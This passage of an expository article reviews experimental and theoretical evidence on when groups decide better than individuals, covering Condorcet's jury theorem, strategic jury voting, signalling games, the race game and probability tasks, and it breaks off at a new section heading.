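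Condorcet's theorem, like the truth-wins formula, assumes independence, and that assumption fails just as easily here. Voters who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness or, if they are language models, trained on much the same text. Suppose that in three cases out of four the evidence is sound and each voter is right with probability 0.7, while in the remaining case the evidence is misleading and each is right with probability 0.3. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 64 per cent of the time, almost as often as if the voters were independent. But a majority of 101 is right only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for independent voters, because it is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. Adding more voters cannot raise the figure above 75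 per cent.

Applying the theorem separately to the sound cases and the misleading ones does not rescue it. The voters are independent within each kind, but in the misleading cases each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. The more of the voters' shared circumstances a theorist holds fixed to make their errors independent, the more likely it is that some of those circumstances make the voters less accurate than a coin toss.

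Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still more likely to be right than small groups. It requires voters' accuracy to exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls below one half by that margin. The example meets this condition, since accuracy is 0.7 three times as often as it is 0.3. A group that mostly faces trick questions would not meet it.

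### Why an honest juror might vote against the evidence

Condorcet assumed that people vote for the answer they think is right. In 1998 the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors who all want a correct verdict can have good reason not to vote that way.

Imagine 12 jurors who must be unanimous to convict, with anything less counting as an acquittal. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and each juror forms a private impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. The jurors want to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. A juror who has the impression that the defendant is innocent can reason as follows:

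1. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. Otherwise the defendant goes free anyway.
2. If the others vote according to their impressions, 11 votes to convict mean that all 11 have an impression of guilt.
3. Eleven impressions of guilt against one of innocence make the odds of guilt more than 4,000 to 1.
4. So in the only situation where this juror's vote matters, the defendant is almost certainly guilty, and the juror should vote to convict.

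If every juror always followed this advice, votes to convict would carry no information and step 2 would fail. In the stable outcome, where no juror can do better by voting differently, jurors with an impression of guilt vote to convict, and with these numbers, jurors with an impression of innocence also do so 82 per cent of the time. The jury then convicts 21 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 per cent of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict and the same jurors followed their own impressions, they would convict 4 per cent of the innocent and acquit 12 per cent of the guilty.

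Requiring a unanimous verdict is meant to protect innocent defendants but can make them more likely to be convicted, although the size of the effect depends on the standard of proof. If jurors want to be 90 per cent sure before they convict, under this rule they convict fewer than 1 per cent of innocent defendants but acquit 86 per cent of guilty ones.

Many people do vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports experiments in which groups of three or six faced a choice like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted these individual votes well, but it predicted group decisions less well.

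Real juries also talk before they vote, which the simplest version of the model leaves out. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials. Jurors with the same aim can tell each other their impressions and then all vote for the verdict the pooled evidence supports, so nobody has to guess what the others know from how they might vote. This depends on the shared aim, because a juror who wants a particular verdict has a reason to misreport what he thinks.

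### Pairs that discount outside opinions

Talking can also make people less willing to learn from anyone else. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Jennifer Mueller asked 252 people, working alone or in pairs, to estimate nine quantities about US geography, population and commerce. Participants then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. Each of the two rounds carried a $30 bonus, minus $1 for every percentage point of error.

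Pairs were more confident than individuals and gave less weight to the outside estimates, moving about 20 per cent of the way towards them on average, while individuals moved 32 per cent. *Two heads are not always better than one* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that the pairs' first estimates were marginally more accurate than the individuals', but that the difference disappeared after the revisions. Minson calculated that the pairs would have ended up significantly more accurate if they had given outside estimates as much weight as individuals did.

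Critics replied that pairs ought to give advice less weight. If a pair's estimate combines two independent opinions, an adviser's opinion is one of three and deserves a third of the weight, whereas for a person working alone it is one of two and deserves half. By those standards, pairs and individuals were about equally stubborn.

Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that their pairs' estimates did not contain two independent opinions, because the partners had started talking before committing to a figure. The pairs' first estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 points when Minson and Mueller averaged the estimates of two people who had worked separately. They also calculated that a pair would have needed to give a single adviser 53 per cent of the weight, rather than a third, to reach the correct answers. Their reply is convincing for their own data, but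 a pair whose members had thought separately would have some reason to discount advice.

Later experiments with German students suggest that pairs treat their two opinions as independent even when they aren't. Pairs gave advice about two-thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, whether or not the partners had made separate estimates before talking.

Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, found that discussion significantly harmed accuracy when partners had not first made their own estimates, because they considered a narrower range of answers. When partners did make their own estimates first, discussion was about as good as simply averaging those estimates for quantities with natural limits, such as percentages, and could help people catch very large errors.

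Separate estimates protect a group only from errors that differ from person to person. If everyone starts with the same false impression, the estimates will agree before anyone has spoken, and the agreement will make the group more confident. In a logic puzzle, a lone dissenter can sometimes overturn such a consensus with an argument that the others can check. But if only one person saw a faint patch correctly, he can offer only his confidence and his vote. If the others all made the same mistake, they are likely to outvote him and to be more confident than he is.

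## Signalling games against a thinking opponent

Unlike playing cards or striped patches, an opponent in a game draws conclusions from what a player does. In the harder versions of Cooper and Kagel's game between a monopolist and a rival, two-person teams matched or beat the truth-wins benchmark, which groups had rarely done in older experiments.

### How the game works

The game is a simplified form of a model that the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published in 1982. Each round has three steps:

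1. A computer makes the monopolist weak (with high costs) or strong (with low costs). The two are equally likely, and only the monopolist learns which it is.
2. The monopolist chooses an output from 1 to 7.
3. The rival sees the output but not the monopolist's type, and either enters the market or stays out.

The rival wants to enter against a weak monopolist and stay out against a strong one. Both types of monopolist earn more if the rival stays out. These are some of their payoffs, in units worth a quarter of a US cent:

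| Output | Weak, rival enters | Weak, rival stays out | Strong, rival enters | Strong, rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 168 | 444 | 276 | 568 |
| 4 | 132 | 408 | 352 | 628 |
| 5 | 56 | 182 | 334 | 610 |
| 6 | −188 | −38 | 316 | 592 |

A player who ignores the rival will choose an output of 2 as a weak monopolist and 4 as a strong one, because those outputs pay the most whether or not the rival enters.

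In the easiest version, the rival earns 250 by staying out, 300 by entering against a weak monopolist and 74 by entering against a strong one. Entering is worthwhile only if the monopolist is at least 78 per cent likely to be weak. If a weak monopolist chooses 2, he reveals that he is weak, the rival enters, and the monopolist earns 168. If he chooses 4, as strong monopolists do, the rival can't tell the two types apart. The monopolist is then equally likely to be weak or strong, so the rival stays out and the weak monopolist earns 408.

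Cooper and Kagel made the game harder by raising the rival's payoffs for entering, to 500 against a weak monopolist and 200 against a strong one. The rival should now enter unless the monopolist is at least 83 per cent likely to be strong. If both types choose 4, the rival enters and a strong monopolist earns only 352. He can do better by choosing 6. A weak monopolist has no reason to choose 6, because he would lose money whatever the rival did, while choosing 2 guarantees him at least 168. A rival who works this out will stay out when he sees a 6, and the strong monopolist will earn 592.

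Weak monopolists have to imitate strong ones in the easy version, while strong monopolists have to separate themselves from weak ones in the harder version. In both versions, the clever choice earns 36 less than the obvious one if the rival responds to both in the same way, and 240 more if it keeps out a rival who would otherwise have entered. It therefore earns more on average if it lowers the chance of entry by more than 13 percentage points.

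In a third version, people who had learned the imitation game came back, played more of it and then had to switch to the separation game, where choosing 4 no longer kept rivals out as they had learned it did.

### Why this counts as a eureka problem

Cooper and Kagel describe the eureka insight as the realisation that the rival learns something from the monopolist's output. A player who realised this could explain it to a teammate in a sentence. The teammate could check it, because after every round the screen listed each monopolist's type and output and each rival's response, for all the pairs in the session.

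This argument requires that beginners overlook the rival's reasoning rather than make a different guess about it. Three observations support that. In the first rounds of the imitation game, weak monopolists mostly chose 2, although individual rivals entered 46 percentage points more often after a 2 than after a 4. Strong monopolists initially played much the same way in both versions, although rivals were far more likely to enter after a 4 in the separation game. In messages to each other, teammates often justified the obvious choice by its high payoffs alone, without mentioning how the rival would interpret it.

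Cooper and Kagel don't think the benchmark suits every game. In an ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who rejects a small offer may understand the game but dislike the division.

### Individuals and teams in three versions

The participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Some played alone against other individuals, and the rest played in pairs against other pairs. Teammates sat at separate computers and exchanged instant messages. They had three minutes to enter the same choice. If they didn't, which was very rare, the computer picked one of them at random to decide. Everyone took turns as monopolist and rival, and a cycle covering both roles usually lasted 12 rounds on a first visit and 8 on a return visit about a week later.

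Cooper and Kagel counted a choice as strategic if a weak monopolist chose 3, 4 or 5 in the imitation game, or a strong one chose 5, 6 or 7 in the separation game. The shares of strategic choices below come from their regression estimates. The benchmark is the chance that at least one of two such individuals would play strategically.

| Version | Cycle | Individuals | Teams | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
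| Imitation | 1 | 47% | 59% | 72% |
| | 2 | 69% | 77% | 90% |
| | 3 | 77% | 82% | 95% |
| Separation | 1 | 15% | 27% | 28% |
| | 2 | 41% | 62% | 65% |
| | 3 | 41% | 75% | 65% |
| | 4 | 45% | 88% | 70% |
| | 5 | 58% | 100% | 82% |
| | 6 | 67% | 96% | 89% |
| Separation, after a switch | 1 | 7% | 54% | 14% |
| | 2 | 25% | 78% | 43% |
| | 3 | 55% | 90% | 80% |

In the imitation game, teams led individuals by 12.5, 7.9 and 4.8 percentage points in successive cycles. Only the first lead was even marginally significant. Teams stayed well below the benchmark throughout. More teams than individuals understood the point immediately, but the individuals then caught up.

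The gap was much larger in the separation game. Teams roughly matched the benchmark on their first visit and mostly beat it on their second. Cooper and Kagel computed the benchmark by drawing random pairs of actual individuals 100,000 times, which is more careful than using the formula but gives a similar result. For the fourth cycle, the benchmark was 70.6 per cent and teams scored 88.4 per cent.

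However, teams had a stronger incentive to play strategically because their rivals were also teams. In the fourth cycle, individual rivals entered 44 per cent of the time after a 4 and 6 per cent after a 6, while rival teams entered 75 per cent of the time after a 4 and never after a 6. Choosing 6 over 4 therefore earned a strong monopolist about 70 more units on average against individuals and about 170 more against teams. Cooper and Kagel estimated that if teams had faced the same entry rates as individuals, they would have played strategically 63.4 per cent of the time in that cycle, which is statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark. With this adjustment, teams generally met the benchmark in the separation game but beat it in only one cycle.

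The adjusted figures may be too low, because Cooper and Kagel used cautious statistical methods that tend to produce a large correction. They would have preferred teams and individuals to play in the same session, against the same rivals, but their software couldn't handle it. The adjusted figures are more relevant to how a team would do in a market full of individuals.

After a switch from imitation to separation, teams clearly beat the benchmark, and entry rates can't explain this in the first two cycles. Individuals who had learned the imitation game did worse at separation than beginners, making strategic choices 7 per cent of the time in the first cycle, compared with 15 per cent for beginners. Experienced teams did twice as well as beginner teams, at 54 per cent compared with 27. Many teams, unlike many individuals, seem to have learned why choosing 4 works and not just that it does.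 For 76 per cent of teams, at least one of the two assistants who coded the messages judged that the team had recognised, in the first round after the switch, that rivals would now behave differently.

Part of this contrast may come from the meaningless labels Cooper and Kagel used, which called the monopolists "A players" and the rivals "B players". Cooper and Kagel (2007), in *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning*, repeated the switch for individuals with labels such as "existing firm" and "output". In the first cycle after the switch, 35 per cent of strong monopolists' choices were strategic, compared with 7 per cent under the meaningless labels. Their improvement over beginners was statistically indistinguishable from that of teams without the helpful labels. An individual who can picture the situation may therefore get some of the benefit of having a partner.

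Teams still did far better than individuals when both had the helpful labels. On their return visit, teams playing as strong monopolists in the separation game chose strategically 94 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for individuals. Cooper and Kagel then changed the story, so that monopolists set prices instead of output, and rearranged the payoff table without altering the logic. Individuals' progress stalled for a cycle, but teams' strategic play rose to 99 per cent. In half of the teams, teammates remarked to each other that the game was essentially the same, and nearly all of the other teams went straight to the right choice. These teams matched the benchmark in their first cycle and beat it in every later one.

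### Does a harder game favour teams?

Cooper and Kagel ranked the three versions by how slowly individuals learned them, with imitation the easiest, separation harder, and separation after a switch the hardest. From this ranking, they conjectured that pairs' lead over individuals grows as strategic play becomes harder to learn.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. If individuals play strategically 77 per cent of the time, teams can lead them by at most 23 points, whereas if individuals do so 7 per cent of the time, teams can lead by up to 93. But this doesn't explain why teams fell short of the benchmark in the easiest version and beat it in the hardest, because the benchmark is also lower when individuals do worse. A more serious problem is that there are only three versions, and they differ in more than difficulty. Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach (2014), in *Does truth win when teams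 reason strategically?*, have since tested the conjecture directly by varying the length of a single game.

Cooper and Kagel suggest that the harder version may take two insights rather than one. At first, a strong monopolist can safely choose 4, because weak ones choose 2. Once weak monopolists start to imitate strong ones, a 4 attracts entry and strong monopolists need to move to 6. Suppose that a player has a 60 per cent chance of having each insight, independently of the other. Someone working alone has both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the benchmark for two people is 1 − 0.64² = 0.59. But a two-person team that can combine its members' insights succeeds if at least one member has each insight. The probability that at least one member has a given insight is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the team has both with probability 0.84² = 0.71.

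Lorge and Solomon had explained Shaw's river-crossing results in much the same way. But Cooper and Kagel acknowledge that a partner who has missed the first insight may be no help in finding the second, so the calculation is optimistic.

Their other explanation is that talking helps people see the game from the rival's side. As one team put it when deciding to play as a strong monopolist, "The 6 pays less but is very clear what we are." About a third of teams had reasoned this way in their conversations by the time they first played strategically, and these teams were more likely to stick with the strategy. In the imitation game, 23 per cent of all teams went back to the obvious choice at their next opportunity, but none of the 27 that had discussed the rival's point of view did. In the separation game, 29 per cent of all teams went back, compared with only one of the 15 that had discussed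 it.

This is suggestive, but more capable teams would probably be more likely both to discuss the rival and to keep playing well. The coding was also rough. Even for the five most common types of remark, the two coders agreed on only 46 per cent of the cases that either had marked. The people who played alone left no record of their thoughts, so there is no way to tell whether they considered the rival's point of view less often than teams did.

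### Advice without conversation

A team has two people who might think of the answer, and who can also explain themselves and respond to each other. In a further experiment, described in a 2015 draft, Cooper and Kagel tried to find out which of these matters. They had players pass advice to others who could not reply, so each advisee benefited from two people's thinking without a conversation.

They also found that players who wrote notes to themselves did no better, so teams' success can't come simply from having to put their thoughts into words.

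People whose adviser had played strategically were somewhat more likely to do so themselves, but they fell well short of the truth-wins benchmark, which assumes that advisees always use an adviser's insight. Among inexperienced advisers who had played strategically, 43 per cent didn't pass the insight on, and women were far less likely than men to pass it on. Of the advisees who did receive such advice, 34 per cent ignored it. Advisees therefore used an adviser's insight only about 38 per cent of the time (0.57 × 0.66).

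In the signalling game, adding a sound explanation to the advice made essentially no difference to whether people took it. This fits poorly with the idea that teams do well because good arguments win, although they often did win in the experiments with printed arguments about Linda and Patrick.

Yet in the 2005 experiment, where teammates could talk in both directions, the coders found someone talking a more insightful partner out of strategic play in only about 1 per cent of teams. One likely reason is that teammates had to enter the same choice, so a player who saw what to do had to tell his partner, and the partner couldn't quietly ignore him. Teammates could also settle disagreements by trying a move and looking at the result. The messages show that players occasionally let a partner make a choice they thought was wrong so that the outcome would convince him, which an adviser who writes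 a note and leaves can't do.

### More sophisticated messages

Penczynski's experiment in *Persuasion* (2015) gave reasoning a bigger role. People played in teams of two, and each sent the other a suggested decision and one written message. Both then made a final decision alone, and the computer picked one of the two at random to count for the team. This gave each player a reason to argue clearly and let Penczynski see who changed their mind after reading which message.

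In one task, 84 participants chose a number from 0 to 100, and the team closest to two-thirds of the average won £20. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should choose 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on down to zero. Two assistants graded each message by how many of these reasoning steps it contained.

Of 22 people whose partner had reasoned further and suggested a lower number, 19 moved towards the suggestion. When the partner had reasoned less far and suggested a higher number, only 9 of 22 did. In a second task, one team hid a treasure in one of four places and another team looked for it. Fifteen of the 35 people who disagreed with a more sophisticated partner adopted that partner's choice, compared with 3 of the 35 who disagreed with a less sophisticated one.

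These results address a slightly different question from the advice experiment, which they seem to contradict. Penczynski compared messages that contained more reasoning with messages that contained less, and the suggested decisions differed too. Cooper and Kagel's finding concerns advice to make the right choice, with and without a reason. Penczynski also says it's impossible to tell from the data whether people understood the more sophisticated argument or just deferred to someone who sounded clever. If they deferred, a sound explanation might be no more persuasive than a confident recommendation.

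People may also find it easier to accept a good argument when they have no argument of their own to defend. In the number game, where people did change their minds, 21 of the 25 people with a more sophisticated partner had shown no strategic reasoning in their own message. In the signalling game, people have a plausible reason to make the wrong choice, because it has the highest payoff in the table whether or not the rival enters.

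A third task shows that a more informative message can also lead people astray. Students guessed the years of historical events, and they were more likely to change their answer if their partner's message contained more facts or a narrower range of dates. One student guessed that Copernicus was born in 1456, but changed his answer to 1630 after reading that his partner placed most of Copernicus's work in the 1650s and 1660s. Copernicus was born in 1473. (Penczynski gives the answer as 1543, the year Copernicus died.) Over all the questions, exchanging messages made some wild guesses less extreme but didn't significantly reduce the average error.

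The number game did not meet the truth-wins standard either, if the truth is the theoretical solution of zero, since a quarter of the participants raised their number after reading the message. But zero is a poor choice if most of the others choose 30 or 40. Cooper and Kagel therefore class this game as a matter of judgement, because a player must guess how logical the others will be as well as reason well. A naive partner can even help with that guess, by reminding the player that some opponents will be confused too. One player who had reasoned his way to 23 raised his answer to 25 after his partner suggested 77 and admitted to having no idea.

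### Where the result might not hold

Cooper and Kagel's teams worked under favourable conditions. Their opponents were outside the team, and both teammates earned the same amount from every choice, so neither could gain by misleading the other. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) varies group size and voting rules in games of bluff, but it also models team members as having a common payoff apart from private disturbances. These experiments can't show what happens when one member would profit from the wrong decision.

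The feedback was also unusually good. By the time most players thought of the strategic choice, someone arguing for a 6 could point to plenty of rivals on the screen who had stayed out after one. Few businesses get feedback like this, and a jury never learns whether its verdict was right. Teams' advantage also took time to develop in the separation game, where on their first visit they only matched the benchmark. In another experiment that Cooper and Kagel discuss, teams of three did no better than individuals in the first round of the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, but then learned faster. So the evidence that teams do better is stronger for repeated problems than for a hard decision they face only once.

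Some games are too subtle for teams to play well, even when members share the payoff and get feedback. In auctions for something worth the same to everyone, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated its value, so a sensible bidder bids below their estimate. James Cox and Stephen Hayne found that groups of five did no better at this than individuals when each group or individual had a single estimate. When each had five estimates, the groups did worse than the individuals in two of four treatments.

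Cooper and Kagel's teams also failed at a harder signalling problem. In two further sessions, experienced teams settled on a signal that cost more than was needed to separate strong monopolists from weak ones. A cheaper signal would have worked if rivals had recognised that a weak monopolist could never gain by sending it. Recognising this takes one more step of the same reasoning about what a move reveals, but here the teams had little chance to discover the mistake through play, because they couldn't learn how rivals would respond to a signal that no one was sending.

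## The race game at several lengths

In the race game, two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total that starts at zero, and whoever brings the total to the target wins. If the target is 21, a player who brings the total to 16 can always win, because the opponent must then make it 17, 18, 19 or 20, and 21 is within reach from all of these. In the same way, a player can always get to 16 from 11, to 11 from 6, and to 6 from 1. The first player can therefore win by opening with 1 and then answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that makes the two add up to 5.

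Brosig-Koch and colleagues used this game to test the conjecture that teams' lead over individuals grows with difficulty. Unlike in the signalling game, the best move doesn't depend on how rivals behave, since a player who has reached 16 can win whatever the opponent does. Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) point out in *Experience and insight in the Race game* that fairness doesn't matter either, because one player's win is the other's loss. Researchers can also make the game harder just by raising the target. The drawback is that the game tests only the ability to plan ahead, since players don't need to work out what their opponent is thinking.

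Planning gets harder the further away the end is. Gneezy and colleagues had 72 people play a version in which they moved a marker 1 to 3 places at a time towards position 15. When a winning move was available, players missed it 33 per cent of the time in the first stretch of the board, 21 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the third. Losing led them to start working backwards from the end. Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler (2010), in *Epiphany in the game of 21*, distinguish between realising that the game might have a neat solution and then finding it. The race game is therefore close to a eureka problem, and anyone who has the solution can explain it in a minute.

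### Twenty-one individuals and twelve pairs

Brosig-Koch and colleagues had 21 students play alone and 24 play in pairs. All were 20 years old, which makes the comparison fairer because the same researchers found in *Exploring the capability to reason backwards* that this kind of reasoning improves between the ages of 6 and 23. Partners sat at separate computers and exchanged text messages. Only one could enter moves, while the other watched a copy of the game. Each win earned €5 for a student playing alone, or €5 for each partner in a pair.

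Everyone played twelve games against a computer, with targets of 19, 3, 29, 8, 11 and 21 and then the same six again. The human side always moved first and could always force a win. The computer took a winning position whenever it could and otherwise moved at random, so a single wrong move lost the game.

Individuals won 41.3 per cent of their games and teams won 57.6 per cent, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). For a truth-wins benchmark, the researchers simulated teams from random pairs of individuals, as Cooper and Kagel had done. They matched the pairs by sex, as in the real teams, and credited each pair with the performance of its better member. The simulated teams won 47.9 per cent of their games on average, and 90 per cent of the simulated sets of twelve fell between 43.8 and 51.4 per cent, well below the real teams' result.

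The researchers then divided the games into short (targets 3 and 8), medium (11 and 19) and long (21 and 29). Real teams beat the simulated ones only in the medium and long games. Brosig-Koch and colleagues concluded that teams create synergies only if a game is complex enough.

The table gives the share of games won at each target, with the first attempt before the second. The last column gives the benchmark, 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the individuals' success rate in each game.

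| Target | Totals to reach on the way | Individuals | Teams | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 8 | 3 | 71%, 81% | 100%, 100% | 92%, 96% |
| 11 | 1, 6 | 48%, 67% | 75%, 92% | 73%, 89% |
| 19 | 4, 9, 14 | 14%, 0% | 25%, 25% | 27%, 0% |
| 21 | 1, 6, 11, 16 | 0%, 14% | 17%, 33% | 0%, 27% |
| 29 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 | 0%, 0% | 8%, 17% | 0%, 0% |

The game was presented as a hunt for buried treasure, and players had to clear some bushes from the screen, without penalty, to see how far away the treasure was. All the teams did this before their first move in every game, but six of the 21 individuals sometimes didn't, and so moved without knowing the target. This didn't matter much to the comparison. After the third game, all but one of the individuals looked first, and the teams' lead was slightly larger in the second six games (17 points) than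 in the first six (15 points).

### How much twelve teams can show

The teams won every short game, but about one in eight of the simulated sets would have too, so even a perfect score was within the range expected by chance. The teams therefore could not have beaten the benchmark in these games. The finding that they gained nothing over their better member is a ceiling effect and doesn't show that short games offer no synergy.

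The long games have the opposite problem. No individual won the first game with a target of 29, so the benchmark is zero and a single winning team beat it. As with Shaw's missionaries puzzle, which none of 21 individuals solved, the true benchmark is probably higher. If 5 per cent of such students could win the game alone, the benchmark for pairs would be nearly 10 per cent, and one win in twelve would be slightly below it. Three-quarters of the teams' total lead over the benchmarks in the table comes from the four games that no individual won.

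Where the benchmark is neither zero nor close to 100 per cent, the teams' lead is small. In the first game with a target of 11, they won 75 per cent against a benchmark of about 73. A few individuals can change the result considerably. Teams won three of twelve in both games with a target of 19, but this was just below the benchmark in the first game and 25 points above it in the second, because the three individuals who had won the first all lost the second. Two of those three had also lost with a target of 8 in between, so luck probably helped them win the first game. A player who knows only that 9 and 14 are good totals has a one-in-four chance of opening with the right number.

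The overall result is more robust, but it also depends on the choice of benchmark. The researchers' simulation compares each team with the member who won more games in total. The stricter truth-wins standard credits a team with every game that either member would have won, which raises the benchmark from 47.9 to about 50 per cent. The real teams' 57.6 per cent is still higher. However, that average comes from twelve teams and has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the benchmark is also uncertain because it is based on only 21 people. One team won all twelve games, and without it the average falls to 53.8 per cent.

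The experiment gives good evidence that pairs beat individuals and fair evidence that they at least match their better member. The evidence that their advantage grows with game length is weaker. Teams led individuals by 12 points in short games, 22 in medium ones and 15 in long ones. Their lead over the stricter benchmark rose steadily, from 3 points to 7 to 12, but a ceiling effect limits the first figure and the last is based on very few wins. Five of the twelve teams won at least one long game, compared with three of the 21 individuals. The formula predicts that about three teams would do so, and if it is right, five or more would do so by chance about one time in five.

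There is still good reason to expect the pattern, because Cooper and Kagel's calculation for two insights applies even more strongly to a long game, which requires several correct moves in a row. If a game has four difficult moves and a person finds each with probability 0.6, the benchmark for two people is 0.24, but a pair that combines its members' moves perfectly wins with probability 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50.

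This applies only as long as the players find the moves one at a time. Someone who grasps the rule of counting back in fives can make all of them, so the length of the game hardly matters. Two teams but no individuals won all six games in the second half, as they would if they had found the rule. But neither teams nor individuals improved significantly from the first half to the second, perhaps because the target kept changing. Gneezy and colleagues' players, who did learn, played to the same target 20 times.

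Results from other games that reward thinking ahead are mixed. Sutter, Czermak and Feri (2013), in *Strategic sophistication of individuals and teams*, estimated that teams play strategically 62 per cent of the time and individuals 40 per cent. If a team played strategically whenever at least one member would have done so alone, even a team of two would reach 64 per cent. But concerns about how the money was divided also affected play, so it is hard to say which choices were mistakes. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, studied a market in which one firm chooses its output before the other. Groups and individuals behaved alike when they played once, but in repeated play groups were further than individuals from the solution that backward reasoning gives for a single round. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a firm in a repeated market may do better by rewarding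 or punishing its rival.

### Tasks on which teams missed the benchmark

Brosig-Koch and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. If two people have chosen A and a third has private evidence for B, the third should usually follow the other two, provided everyone's evidence is equally reliable. Fahr and Irlenbusch's *Who follows the crowd* (2011) had found that groups were more willing than individuals to abandon their own evidence in this way.

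When the crowd and the private evidence conflicted, only 55.5 per cent of individuals' decisions were rational, compared with 97.4 per cent of their other decisions. Teams fell short of the truth-wins benchmark on the easy decisions, but on the hard ones the shortfall was no longer significant. The researchers call this somewhat similar to their own result, but it supports that result only weakly because the teams never beat the benchmark. On the easy decisions, the benchmark is above 99.9 per cent even for two people, so almost any mistake would put a team below it.

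Teams fell short more clearly in three experiments that involved little or no strategy. *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2007) tested whether people can revise a probability after seeing new evidence. The computer secretly chose a good or a bad state, with equal chances. The left side of the screen had six face-down cards; four were winners in the good state and two in the bad one. The right side also had six, all winners in the good state and none in the bad one. The player drew a card from the left, learned whether it was the winning colour, put it back and then chose which side to draw from for money.

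A winning card makes the good state twice as likely as the bad one. The right side then wins 6 times in 9 and the left side 5 times in 9, so the player should switch to the right. After a losing card, the left side wins 4 times in 9 and the right side 3 times in 9, so the player should stay on the left. Individuals chose the worse side 29.4 per cent of the time, pairs 24.3 per cent and groups of three 9.2 per cent. If groups had chosen correctly whenever at least one member saw the right answer, the error rates would have been about 10 per cent for pairs and 3.5 per cent for groups of three.

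In the simplest version, people chose between winning on five numbers out of nine and winning on six. Nine of 104 individuals chose the worse option, as did two of 66 pairs and none of 21 groups of three. Teams came closest to the benchmark on this task, the easiest one, the opposite of what the difficulty conjecture predicts.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, used a well-known question about Linda, who is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? The first must be at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People could talk in pairs or threes before each gave their own answer.

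| Share of wrong answers | Alone | Pairs | Benchmark for pairs | Threes | Benchmark for threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for the right answer | 58% | 48% | 34% | 26% | 20% |
| $4 for the right answer | 33% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

When offered a reward, pairs came close to the benchmark. But in six of the 47 pairs one partner answered correctly and the other didn't, so having someone with the right answer was not always enough. The economist Colin Camerer has suggested that some people might resist the argument because they take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer isn't a mistake.

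Charness and colleagues offered two explanations for why teams had done better in Cooper and Kagel's signalling game. Strategic games are more complex, which might leave more room for synergy, and those teams had 24 to 32 attempts rather than one. The race game suggests that teams don't need long practice to outperform individuals, since they were ahead from the start.

*Same Process, Different Outcomes* (Casari, Zhang and Jackson, 2015) provides the most direct evidence against the difficulty conjecture. Participants made an offer for a company whose value only the seller knew. The company was worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller, and a computerised seller accepted any offer that at least matched the seller's value. In the easy version, that value was equally likely to be 38, 60, 90, 130 or 240. The best offer was 60, which earned 5.4 on average. An offer of 90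 earned only 2.4 on average, because the seller accepted it only if the value was 38, 60 or 90. A buyer who overlooked this could think 90 a bargain, since the average value of about 112 to the seller made the company look worth about 167 to the buyer. In the difficult version, the value could be any whole number from 21 to 120. The best offer was 42, and anything above 63 lost money on average.

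In groups of three, each member first posted a proposal. The members then exchanged messages for two minutes and had to agree on an offer. The table shows how often offers were optimal or, in the difficult version, close to optimal.

| | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, last eight rounds | 35% | 23% |
| Groups, last eight rounds | 52% | 18% |
| Groups, all 20 rounds | 51% | 13% |
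| Benchmark for groups | 66% | 53% |

Because members posted their proposals first, Casari and colleagues could see how groups settled disagreements. Groups chose the middle proposal, or something close to it, in 77 per cent of disagreements in the easy version and 68 per cent in the difficult one. They showed no particular tendency to choose the best proposal. Taking the middle proposal helps if most members are roughly right and does harm if most are wrong, which explains why groups did better than individuals in one version and worse in the other. Members could have blocked a bad offer by refusing to agree, since earning nothing is better than an expected loss, but every group always reached agreement.

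Discussion can do more than take the average of people's opinions, though. In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the effects of discussion and the voting rule, and found that both mattered on tasks with a right answer.

The benchmark for the difficult version is probably too high. Casari and colleagues counted any offer from 31 to 53 as near-optimal, a range that covers 23 per cent of the possible values. Before the groups formed, 22 per cent of their members' offers fell in that range, about as many as random choice would produce. Many of the people with a good proposal may therefore have had no argument for it. Feedback helped them little, because a worse offer can make money while the best one loses it. In the easy version, an offer of 90 makes 45 when the company's value is 90, but the best offer loses 3 when the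 value is 38.

This suggests that a problem can be difficult in two ways. Raising the target in the race game adds steps, but players can check each one the same way, by trying the opponent's four replies. Adding possible values to the company game makes the right offer harder to find and harder to defend to a partner who prefers another. Teams should gain much more from the first kind of difficulty than from the second.

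## Room assignment and the twenty-task experiment

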